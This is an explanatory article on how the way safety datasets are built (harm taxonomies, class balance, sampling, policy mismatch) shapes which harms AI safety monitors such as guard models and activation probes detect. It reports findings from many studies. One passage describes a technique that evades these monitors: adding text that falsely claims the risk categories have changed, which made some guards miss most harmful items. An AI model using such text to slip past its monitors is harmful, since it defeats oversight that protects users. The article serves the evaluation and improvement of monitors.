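# How the construction of safety benchmarks shapes which harms a monitor detects

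## What a monitor learns from labelled examples

A monitor is a classifier that reads what people ask an AI system, or what the system writes or does in response, and labels it harmful or not. Companies run monitors alongside their models to block an exchange, steer the reply or send the case to a reviewer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind built monitors for its Gemini models because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not robust enough on its own.

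Most monitors learn what counts as harmful from a safety dataset, which is a collection of labelled prompts, replies or records of an AI agent's actions. A safety benchmark is the same kind of dataset, used for testing. People often build both from the same sources and with the same list of harms in mind, so a harm they overlook can be missing from both the examples the monitor learns from and the test that should have exposed the gap.

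Monitor builders follow roughly the same steps each time. They draw up a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. They collect prompts and replies, often with help from a red team, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They write guidelines for the annotators who label the cases, and settle disagreements between annotators. They split the data into training and test sets, and remove test items that also appear in the training set. Then they train the monitor, test it (ideally on other people's data too), check which cues it relies on, and compare the test set with the traffic the monitor will process in use.

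### Three kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model that gives safety verdicts, usually after being fine-tuned (trained further) on a safety dataset. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. The model's input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, a statement of whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. The probability it assigns to that first word serves as a score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy in force.

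A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a conversation. The probe turns them into a score, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. A probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already done most of the work, and it can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply.

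The third kind is a general-purpose language model used as a judge, with only written instructions to guide it. The developer adds the text to the end of a fixed prompt and takes the verdict from the model's answer. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of chatbots built for companionship, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges without giving them any examples. Some models fall between this kind and guard models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that OpenAI fine-tuned for safety classification but that take the developer's policy as input each time they run.

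No kind of monitor performs best in every setting. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a monitor that ran the language model Kimi K3 over the text caught 72.7 per cent, with thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation cases. Kramár and colleagues got their best results with a probe that handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than one in ten, to a language model.

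### Learning from labels

Training a guard model or a probe means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the labels. For each example, the monitor produces a probability that the content is harmful, and a loss function turns any disagreement with the label into a penalty. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the correct label; *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for its guard model. If the label is "harmful", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. The training procedure averages the loss over a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many times. Training a probe changes only the probe's parameters, not the monitored model's.

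Training rewards a monitor for matching the labels, however it does so. The monitor can therefore lower its loss by learning a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but does not make the content harmful. The mix of safe and unsafe examples also affects its judgments. The Qwen Team found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 led its guard model to label some borderline cases "safe" instead of "unsafe".

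A prompted judge skips this training and relies on its instructions for part of what a trained monitor learns from labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of one judge model's prompt, across twelve versions, shifted the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points.

A builder trains a monitor on a training set and tests it on a separate test set, which is held back until the end because a monitor can do well on examples it has already seen without being able to judge new ones. *CompanionSafe* used 16,846 examples for training and 857 for testing. Many builders also hold back a third set, the validation set, to choose the threshold.

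A test is in-distribution (ID) if its data comes from the same collection effort as the training data. Inan and colleagues made an ID test by randomly dividing their data, with three parts for training and one for evaluation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data collected differently, with other sources, annotators or formats. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained two monitors of the same design, one on the dataset WildGuardMix and the other on AEGIS 2.0, and tested both monitors on each dataset. The monitor trained on WildGuardMix had the higher F1 score (explained below) on the WildGuardMix test, 87.7 against 79.0, while the one trained on AEGIS 2.0 had the higher score on the AEGIS 2.0 test, 87.5 against 81.6.

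Training a monitor on data similar to the test data gives it an advantage that distorts comparisons between kinds of monitor. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes beat much larger prompted models on the WildGuardMix test, but notes that the larger models had not been tuned to data in that style.

### An invented dataset and its scores

This section and later ones use an invented dataset of 10,000 labelled exchanges, 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful. Suppose a builder trains a monitor on a separate collection with the same mix and tests it on these 10,000.

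| Harm (invented data) | Exchanges | Share of dataset | Recall | Exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 3,000 | 30% | 95% | 2,850 |
| Violence | 1,700 | 17% | 90% | 1,530 |
| Self-harm | 250 | 2.5% | 60% | 150 |
| Fraud | 50 | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| All harms | 5,000 | 50% | 90.8% | 4,540 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. Pooled over all harms, recall is 4,540 of 5,000, or 90.8 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 250 of the 5,000 harmless exchanges, the rate is 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 4,540 of 4,790, or 94.8 per cent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), an average that stays low unless both are high. Here it is 92.7 per cent.

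All four measures depend on where the builder sets the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

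A monitor can have a high AUC but poor recall at the strict thresholds that a live product needs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that could lead to significant harm. Their chosen probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, their best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent.

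*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) compares guard models on 40 datasets, 19 of which contain only unsafe items. Recall is the only metric that means much on those 19, and a monitor that flagged every input would have a recall of 100 per cent.

### Why a rare harm weighs so little

The average loss that training minimises is a weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_k p_k R_k$$

Here p_k is harm k's share of the dataset, and R_k is the monitor's average loss on that harm. The harmless exchanges are one more group in the sum, with their own share. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) applies the same decomposition to any predictor's error over groups in a population.

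Fraud has a share of 0.005 in the invented dataset. If the monitor's average loss on fraud fell from 1.6 to 0.1, which would turn a nearly useless fraud detector into a good one, L would fall by 0.0075. Reducing the loss on hate and harassment by just 0.025 lowers L by the same amount. Fraud therefore has little influence on training, and if features that help with fraud slightly hurt performance on hate speech, dropping them can lower L. A harm with no examples has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to L however badly the monitor does on it.

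The headline score, pooled recall, also gives more weight to common harms. If the monitor missed every fraud case, pooled recall would fall only from 90.8 to 90.6 per cent. If it caught them all, pooled recall would rise to 91.6, but the builder could achieve the same result by raising recall on hate and harassment from 95 to about 96.3. The builder can check for this by computing recall for each harm separately. The unweighted mean of the four recalls is 66.25 per cent, far below the pooled figure. *CompanionSafe* reports a similar average, macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of its 13 harm categories and the safe class. However, its test set has only 528 unsafe examples, about 41 per category on average, so the score for any one harm is based on few cases.

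Models trained to minimise average loss often perform badly on small groups, a familiar result in machine learning that *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) treats as background. There is less direct evidence for categories of harm. In *SHARD* (2026), a classifier that sorts prompts into five harm categories reached an F1 of 0.945 on harm and misuse but 0.857 on privacy and property. The paper gives fewer training examples as a likely cause of the lower score but does not test this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies chat models that learn to refuse, not monitors, but the pattern is similar. After standard training, the models gave harmful replies to 29.7 per cent of test prompts from categories that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training data, compared with 16.5 per cent for the more common categories. Rare categories may also be harder in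 themselves, and neither comparison separates this from the effect of having fewer examples.

A builder can give rare harms more weight in the loss, but only if the dataset contains examples of them. Rolf and colleagues found that such reweighting can help, though less than a better-composed dataset does, and that it makes the results unstable when a group is badly underrepresented.

### Why a missing harm is not always a blind spot

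The formula describes the pressure that training exerts. It does not fix what the monitor can do at the end, because R_k for one harm also depends on what the monitor picks up elsewhere. Rolf and colleagues model this with a second equation, which in simplified letters reads

$$R_k \approx A_k\, n_k^{-a} + B_k\, n^{-b} + C_k$$

where n_k is the number of training examples from group k, n is the number from all groups together, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. The middle term lets examples of other groups reduce the loss on group k. The model holds only above some minimum number of examples from the group itself, so it covers rare harms but not absent ones.

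The results for Llama Guard are consistent with the idea that a monitor can detect a harm that is rare in its labelled examples. Its dataset of 13,997 prompts included 89 on self-harm and 1,750 on violence and hate. Yet the model's AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, was 0.842 for self-harm and 0.857 for violence and hate. It was lower for sexual content, at 0.692, with 283 prompts. The self-harm score is a rough estimate because only a quarter of the prompts, about 22, were used for testing.

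Islam and Surdeanu tested whether a monitor can detect harms it has seen no examples of. They removed four topics from their training data and compared the resulting monitor with one trained on everything. Without those topics, F1 rose from 98.7 to 100 on violence, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 on fraud, and stayed at 98.9 on one category of misinformation. On copyright violations, it fell from 87.3 to 62.2. They conclude that the monitor had learned general signs of unsafe content. The copyright result suggests that detecting an unseen harm depends on having closely related harms in the training data, which still included a second misinformation category, cyberattacks and hate speech, but nothing as close to copyright violations.

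Much of this generalisation probably comes from pretraining, the earlier phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of ordinary text. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small probes on the unchanged activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores of 83 and 84 per cent on two safety benchmarks, so the model already contained usable information about harm. Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral 7B, a general model with no safety fine-tuning, the written policy of MD-Judge, a guard model built on Mistral 7B. The prompted model often beat the fine-tuned one. MD-Judge kept a clear lead on ToxicChat (F1 of 0.816 against 0.671) and BeaverTails (0.887 against 0.740), but it had been trained on the training portions of both datasets.

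Input format is one of the limits on a monitor's generalisation that a taxonomy does not reveal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final replies and reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. For 14 of the 18, prompts were the easiest and reasoning traces the hardest. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent records, and trained a small Qwen3Guard model on them. Its F1 on an outside benchmark of agent records rose by 56.57 points, which shows how little its earlier training had carried over to that format.

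Naming a new harm is also harder than flagging it. *ProGuard* (2025) deleted half the categories from several taxonomies and tested whether guard models could tell if unsafe content fell inside or outside the remaining categories. Most models struggled. A guard model may therefore flag a harm that its builders never listed but assign it to the wrong category, so an auditor who counts flags by category will miss it.

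## Choosing the list of harms

Inan and colleagues say a harm taxonomy needs categories, which become the classifier's classes, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each category. They wrote their own categories for Llama Guard because they found no single standard, and they present them as a sample of risks, not a full list. Other builders also have to decide which harms to include, how finely to divide them, whose rules to follow, and what to do with content that fits no category.

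### What goes on the list

Leaving a harm off the list can raise a monitor's score. If annotators mark content as harmful only when it fits a category, everything else counts as harmless. In the invented dataset, the monitor caught 10 of the 50 fraud cases. If the builder had never listed fraud, all 50 would be labelled "harmless". The 40 that the monitor missed would count as correct decisions, and recall would rise from 90.8 to 91.5 per cent (4,530 of 4,950). The 10 that it flagged would count as false positives, and they would be the only sign in the results that the list omitted fraud.

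Borrowing a framework can also remove harms from a benchmark. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) built a test from four older datasets, sorted the contents under the headings of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and kept only what fell under "safety". This left 103 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, one of the four datasets. They put the 132 requests about cybercrime and other illegal activity under "security" and the 65 about misinformation under "accountability", and also dropped the 100 about copyright. A guard could therefore miss every request for malware without lowering its score on this test.

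Taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide harms. Harsh and colleagues count 4 categories for Google's ShieldGemma, 13 for WildGuard, 14 for Llama Guard 4 and 23 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety. *AEGIS* (2024), which introduces an NVIDIA safety dataset, acknowledges that broad categories may be easier to predict. But it objects that Llama Guard's list combines violence with hate, and sexual content about minors with other sexual content, because customers and moderators need those distinctions. Auditors also need them, because a monitor can score well on "violence and hate" while missing much of the hate.

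Each list also reflects somebody's rules. *AEGIS* started from the categories shared by three company lists (OpenAI's moderation service, the toxicity scorer Perspective and Llama Guard), partly because shared categories simplify evaluation. That method favours harms that companies already moderate. Other builders take their categories from laws or from the hazard list published by MLCommons, an industry consortium.

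In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe the small guard they built for Russian and English. They are unusually open that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and is not a general definition of harm. They treat the question of what counts as unsafe under politics or religion as a product decision. The policy text in the guard's prompt includes "false authority info" and "military disinfo" under politics, which builders in other countries might leave out. The paper leaves one further category, with 2,948 training rows, unnamed, but the prompt file that comes with the model names it.

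Every category has borderline content. The Aegis taxonomy has a "Needs Caution" label for it, so that annotators do not have to call it unsafe and operators can decide later whether to block it. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict serves the same purpose, and how testers count it can change a guard's ranking. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen3Guard had a recall of 84.0 per cent, the highest of 14 guards. Counting it as safe would have reduced recall to 46.8 per cent and put the guard tenth.

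### Five taxonomies and a disputed case

The next table lists five taxonomies that recur in the literature on guard models. The BeaverTails entry comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), and the MLCommons entry follows how Oblakov and colleagues matched their own categories to the MLCommons codes.

| Taxonomy | What annotators judge | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | A user's message or an assistant's reply | One for violence and hate together, one for all sexual content |
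| Aegis | A prompt or an exchange | Adds profanity, threats and "Needs Caution" to categories shared with company lists |
| BeaverTails | A question and its answer together | 14, including animal abuse, controversial topics and non-violent unethical behaviour |
| WildGuardMix | A prompt or a reply | 13 in WildGuard, its companion guard |
| MLCommons | A hazard list that others apply to their own data | 14 codes; drugs, financial crime and child labour all fall under non-violent crime |

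Suppose a user who wants to skip work for a concert asks for a message that will convince their boss they are ill, and the assistant writes it. BeaverTails has a category for non-violent unethical behaviour, which plausibly covers the lie, so the exchange counts as harmful under that list. The MLCommons codes cover harms such as crimes, hate, sexual content, self-harm, weapons and elections. An everyday lie fits none of these, so MLCommons would label the same exchange harmless. A guard that correctly follows one list will therefore be marked wrong on this exchange in a test that uses the other.

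Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the assistant refuses. The labels can differ even though both lists cover burglary. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together and ask whether the answer removes the risk, so a good refusal makes the pair safe. In a dataset that labels prompts alone, the same request is harmful. *CourtGuard* (2026), which examined why labels flip between safe and unsafe, attributes the flips in BeaverTails to this difference in what is judged and to broad, subjective categories that have no close match in MLCommons-style lists.

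Categories can also overlap within one taxonomy. In BeaverTails, one exchange can carry several labels, and the labels for discrimination and hate speech correlate at 0.41. Adding up the category counts therefore overstates the number of harmful exchanges.

### How uneven the counts are

A category on the list may have very few examples. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard on 464,092 rows, of which 192,464 are unsafe. Cybercrime has 7,621 rows, politics 404 and Nazi propaganda 31. Coarser categories would hide how few examples some harms have. Offensive language, religion, discrimination and Nazi propaganda all map to the MLCommons hate code, which would have 10,886 rows.

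The paper's 14 categories account for 18.2 per cent of the unsafe rows, and the unnamed category for another 1.5 per cent. The remaining 154,503 rows, about 80 per cent, have no category. The guard still learns from them to answer "unsafe", and some may well concern Nazi propaganda or other harms with few categorised examples.

The test of the guard used 110 harmful and 110 harmless Russian requests for each topic. The harmless requests stay close to the harmful topic. For fascism, they are about its history.

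| Topic | Training rows with this category | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 7,621 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Self-harm | 3,742 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Weapons | 1,916 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Politics | 404 | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Nazi propaganda | 31 | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| Copyright infringement | none | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Military conflict | none | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Extremism | none | 0.0% | 12.7% |

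The guard missed 5 of the 110 requests in the fascism test and 12 of the 110 on cybercrime, which has about 246 times as many labelled rows. The guard therefore does not necessarily miss more requests on topics with few labelled rows. The three topics without a training category did not have unusually high miss rates either, though the guard flagged more than one in eight of the harmless requests on each. These results may somewhat overstate the guard's performance because the authors wrote the test and consulted it during development, although an overlap check found almost no shared items.

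BeaverTails is similarly uneven. According to *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), the training split of its largest version has 14,774 rows on privacy violations, 2,024 on self-harm and 1,664 on child abuse. The test split has 1,743, 232 and 176. The fewer test cases a category has, the less precisely anyone can measure a guard's recall on it. If a guard catches 90 per cent of the harmful cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,743 cases and 4.4 points with 176. CatQA, another dataset in the same paper, has 50 questions in each of its 11 categories, which avoids the imbalance but gives a margin of about 8 points. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of test cases in each category as well as the recall.

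### Blind spot or different policy?

When a guard misses content that a test labels harmful, the guard may have failed to recognise a harm that its policy covers, or its policy may not cover that harm at all. Let u be the share of harmful test items outside the guard's policy. Then

$$R = (1-u)\,R_{\text{in}} + u\,R_{\text{out}}$$

where R is the overall recall, and R_in and R_out are recall on the items inside and outside the policy. Take a guard whose policy leaves out violence, and test it on the invented dataset, where violence makes up 34 per cent of the harmful cases. If it applies its policy perfectly and flags nothing else, its recall is 66 per cent.

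An auditor can mark each harmful test item as inside or outside the guard's written policy and compute recall for each group (R_in and R_out). A low R_in means that the guard misses harms that its policy covers. A low R_out with a high R_in means that the misses come from a mismatch between the policy and the test. Both are problems for an operator who needs to catch the missed harms, but a low R_in calls for better training, while a low R_out calls for a different policy or guard.

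*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace improvised taxonomies with rules drawn from existing policies. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including platform rules, professional codes and laws such as the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o helped turn them into over 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, language models with weak safety training wrote examples that break it, and models then rewrote these into harmless examples on the same topic. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items, and the team tested 19 guards on it. The table gives F1 scores for four of the guards, averaged where a domain has several parts.

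| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 71.2 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 39.4 |
| General regulation | 73.1 | 61.5 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Human resources | 79.4 | 74.4 | 38.1 | 25.5 |
| Finance | 90.4 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 1.9 |
| Law | 80.2 | 76.4 | 56.6 | 2.8 |
| Education | 80.0 | 69.4 | 33.5 | 18.2 |
| Code generation | 63.8 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 25.3 |
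| Cybersecurity | 85.0 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 51.3 |

Differences in policy probably explain many of the lowest scores. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and its recall in finance was 1 per cent. The regulation items include subliminal manipulation and bias in insurance, which general-purpose taxonomies seldom list. A policy gap may also help explain why scores varied across Instagram's rules. The 19 guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation.

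A longer list can also make detection of some harms worse. On the same Instagram rules, average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

A different part of the study gives the clearest evidence that guards miss harms their own policies cover. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five of the strongest guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead a guard, for example by falsely stating that the risk categories had changed. On average, Granite Guardian 5B then missed 92.8 per cent of these items and WildGuard missed 19.8 per cent. Both guards had flagged the same content without the added text, so a difference in policy cannot explain these misses.

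Harsh and colleagues built a test of 79,331 samples and ran fourteen guards on it. The test covers eight categories, including violence, harassment and profanity, but 85 per cent of the samples come from one source, RealToxicityPrompts. An item from that source counts as unsafe if an automated scorer, Perspective, gave it more than 0.5 on any of seven kinds of toxicity. Recall over the whole test ranged from 84.0 per cent for Qwen3Guard to 15.8 per cent for MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier. Llama Guard 4 reached 33.3 per cent.

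Llama Guard 4 missed 19.3 per cent of the violent content, 81.4 per cent of the harassment and 87.9 per cent of the profanity. EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier, caught 92.3 per cent of the profanity but only 18.6 per cent of the violence. Llama Guard may have missed so much profanity because its policy does not treat swearing as harmful in itself. This is likelier than the paper's suggestion that the guard relies on keywords instead of meaning, since swear words are among the easiest things to find by keyword. The misses on violence are better evidence that the guard fails to detect harm, because nearly every guard's policy covers violence.

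The choice of cut-off also affects measured recall. Raising the toxicity threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of samples labelled unsafe from 90.6 to 24.5 per cent and increased Qwen3Guard's recall from 71.2 to 92.3 per cent, although the guard's verdicts stayed the same. Many of its misses at the lower threshold were therefore mildly toxic texts, which a reasonable policy might allow.

Hu (2026) concludes in *Safety-Flag* that guards can miss more harmful items outside the coverage that their makers document. Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of several benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. The guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, which flagged 32.9 per cent of harmless items. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2 per cent, including most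 of those from BeaverTails.

Careless labelling is unlikely to explain the misses, because two other language models relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels and agreed closely with them (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.87 and 0.89). ShieldGemma's misses probably reflect a mismatch between its policy, which has four harm types, and the benchmark, which has 14. The cause is less clear for Llama Guard 3, because its miss rate is averaged over benchmarks that define harm differently and includes items both inside and outside its policy.

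### Harms, languages and regions that datasets neglect

Comparing a guard with a benchmark cannot reveal a harm that both leave out. Reviewing many datasets can help find such gaps. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* that existing benchmarks concentrate on open toxicity and neglect subtle bias, leaks of private information and risky medical, legal or financial advice. They assembled their own benchmark of 106 categories from earlier datasets without new human annotation, so it organises known harms better but cannot add a harm missing from all its sources.

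Safety datasets often reuse content from older ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. A harm left out of an early dataset can therefore also be missing from many later ones.

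The same review found that 113 of the 144 datasets, or 78.5 per cent, are in English only. Ten are in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies that cover other languages. Indo-European languages appear in 84.6 per cent of the datasets, while the Turkic, Dravidian and Uralic families each appear in fewer than 11 per cent. Toxicity is the most frequent topic. The number of categories ranges from one to 44, and their names and definitions vary so much that the datasets are hard to combine.

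Many teams build benchmarks in other languages by automatically translating English prompts, but Krasnodębska and colleagues report that the translations often contain errors and leave out local political and social concerns. A benchmark based on real rules can also miss local concerns if the rules come from only a few places. Most of PolyGuard's policies, for example, come from Western institutions and global platforms.

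In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) argue for data that starts from local culture. One of their examples is a prompt that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim, which leading guards let through. Another is a custom that belongs at the start of the new year festival Songkran in Myanmar but would be out of place at that point in Thailand. A guard without this cultural knowledge cannot recognise the offence in any language. The team had language models write and label about 870,000 examples for each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including English, on 53 cultural topics. Native speakers checked a sample and rated 79.5 per cent of it as high quality.

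The results support the argument, though the gains are modest. On one set of cultural prompts in Southeast Asian languages, their largest guard had an AUPRC of 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 59.4 for the largest ShieldGemma. On the English part of that set, the scores were 59.7, 54.2 and 58.7. Guards trained mostly on English also did poorly on cultural content in English, so language is not the only problem. Some of the same researchers created the benchmark, so it may favour their approach.

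Tasawong and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, adding general safety data improved scores on general benchmarks but lowered them on cultural content, as one would expect from the weighted sum in the previous section.

### Guards that read a written policy

Some builders answer that guards no longer need a fixed list of harms. If a guard takes its policy as input, an operator can add a harm by writing a paragraph about it, without collecting data or retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and Oblakov and colleagues list newer guards that also accept a policy at run time, including SingGuard, Shieldstral and YuFeng-XGuard. *CourtGuard* proposes a framework that adapts any underlying model to a new policy without further training.

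Guards of this type do well on standard tests. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on 19 groups of benchmarks and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard came first with 0.764, SingGuard-2B second with 0.755 and Shieldstral fourth with 0.742. But the researchers ran each guard with its published prompt format, on benchmarks that mostly cover familiar harms, so the ranking reflects how well the guards work as supplied and provides little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar policy.

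In the comparison of 14 guards, gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 24.9 per cent, and DynaGuard, which also accepts changing policies, had 66.6 per cent. These figures are weak evidence against guards that read policies, because most of the labels came from a toxicity score, and no written policy corresponds to a score above 0.5.

Two experiments from the previous section address the question more directly, but they suggest different answers. Bassani and Sanchez's prompted model often outperformed the fine-tuned guard whose policy it used. But most guards struggled in the *ProGuard* test with deleted categories, which resembles what a guard must do when an operator changes its policy. Model size may matter too. Oblakov and colleagues gave a policy prompt to Qwen3-0.6B, the small model underlying their guard, before any safety training. It missed 87 per cent of the harmful requests in an English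 test, whereas the finished guard missed 20.6 per cent. They caution that the prompt and scoring differed between the two runs, so training may not explain the whole gap.

A benchmark builder can test whether a guard follows the policy in its prompt by running the same items under two policies that differ in one category, with separate labels for each policy. The guard's verdict should change on exactly the items whose labels differ. A guard that flags the same items under both policies is relying on what it learned in training rather than on the policy in its prompt.

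Even a guard that passes this test depends on the person who writes its policy. The guard lets an operator respond within hours to a harm that somebody has noticed, but it can still miss a harm that nobody thought to include in the policy.

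## Collecting prompts and replies

Builders need examples of each harm on their list, and random sampling rarely supplies enough. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would therefore contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones, spread over every kind of abuse. So builders search for harmful text by keyword or topic, take it from real conversations with chatbots, write it themselves, or have a language model write it. Each method supplies some harms more easily than others and leaves traits in the text that a monitor can use as shortcuts.

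### Text gathered by keyword or topic

Wiegand and colleagues studied the first method in online posts, before chatbots were widely used. They trained the same text classifier on each of six datasets of abusive language. For three of the datasets, the builders started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding posts from users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the builders chose topics, pages or search words likely to turn up abuse.

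| Dataset | How its builders sampled | Abusive posts with a known abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Mean F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Random, boosted | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Random, boosted | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Random, boosted | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | By topic | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | By topic | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar | By topic | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

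Abuse expressed through sarcasm or stereotypes, without abusive words, should be harder to detect, and the scores in the fourth column mostly fall as such abuse becomes more common. The exception is the Waseem dataset, where fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain a known abusive word, yet the classifier scored 80.5.

The explanation lies in the search words. They turned up many tweets about whether women are fit to be football commentators, and a large share of those tweets were sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" appear almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues found these words by ranking the vocabulary by pointwise mutual information, which compares the rate of abuse among posts containing a word w with the rate in the whole dataset:

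$$\text{PMI}(w) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{abusive} \mid w)}{P(\text{abusive})}$$

A score of zero means the word carries no information about the label. In the Warner dataset, 14.3 per cent of posts are abusive, but almost 80 per cent of mentions of the word "Jew" occur in abusive posts, which gives the word a score of about 2.5. The ten highest-ranked words in the Founta dataset are nearly all insults or obscenities, while most of the top ten in the Waseem dataset are not abusive.

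The researchers then ran the Waseem classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70 per cent of them abusive, although at most 5 per cent were. When they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, its F1 on the Waseem data fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Two accounts had also written more than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99 per cent of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising those people's style and favourite subjects.

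The six datasets come from different websites, so the table alone cannot show that sampling caused the gaps between them. The football test is better evidence because the new tweets came from the same platform as the training data.

Topic search finds abuse that random sampling tends to miss. In the three datasets built by topic search, 49 to 67 per cent of abusive posts contain no known abusive word, compared with 23 to 35 per cent in the others. But topic search finds this abuse only on topics people thought to search for, and a classifier may detect it there for the wrong reason. In a later position paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand argues that the design of existing datasets makes such abuse hard to learn, and proposes dividing it into subtypes and studying each separately.

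A builder can repeat the word ranking on any labelled dataset in a few minutes. If innocent words rank high, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen posts that contain them, most of which will be harmless. They also suggest limiting the number of posts from each author.

### Real conversations with chatbots

People post opinions on social media, but they ask a chatbot questions and give it instructions, and a harmful instruction can be polite. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this difference matters, using 10,166 first messages that users had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023. The researchers labelled 7.1 per cent of the messages toxic. These included jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content, which made up 1.75 per cent of all messages.

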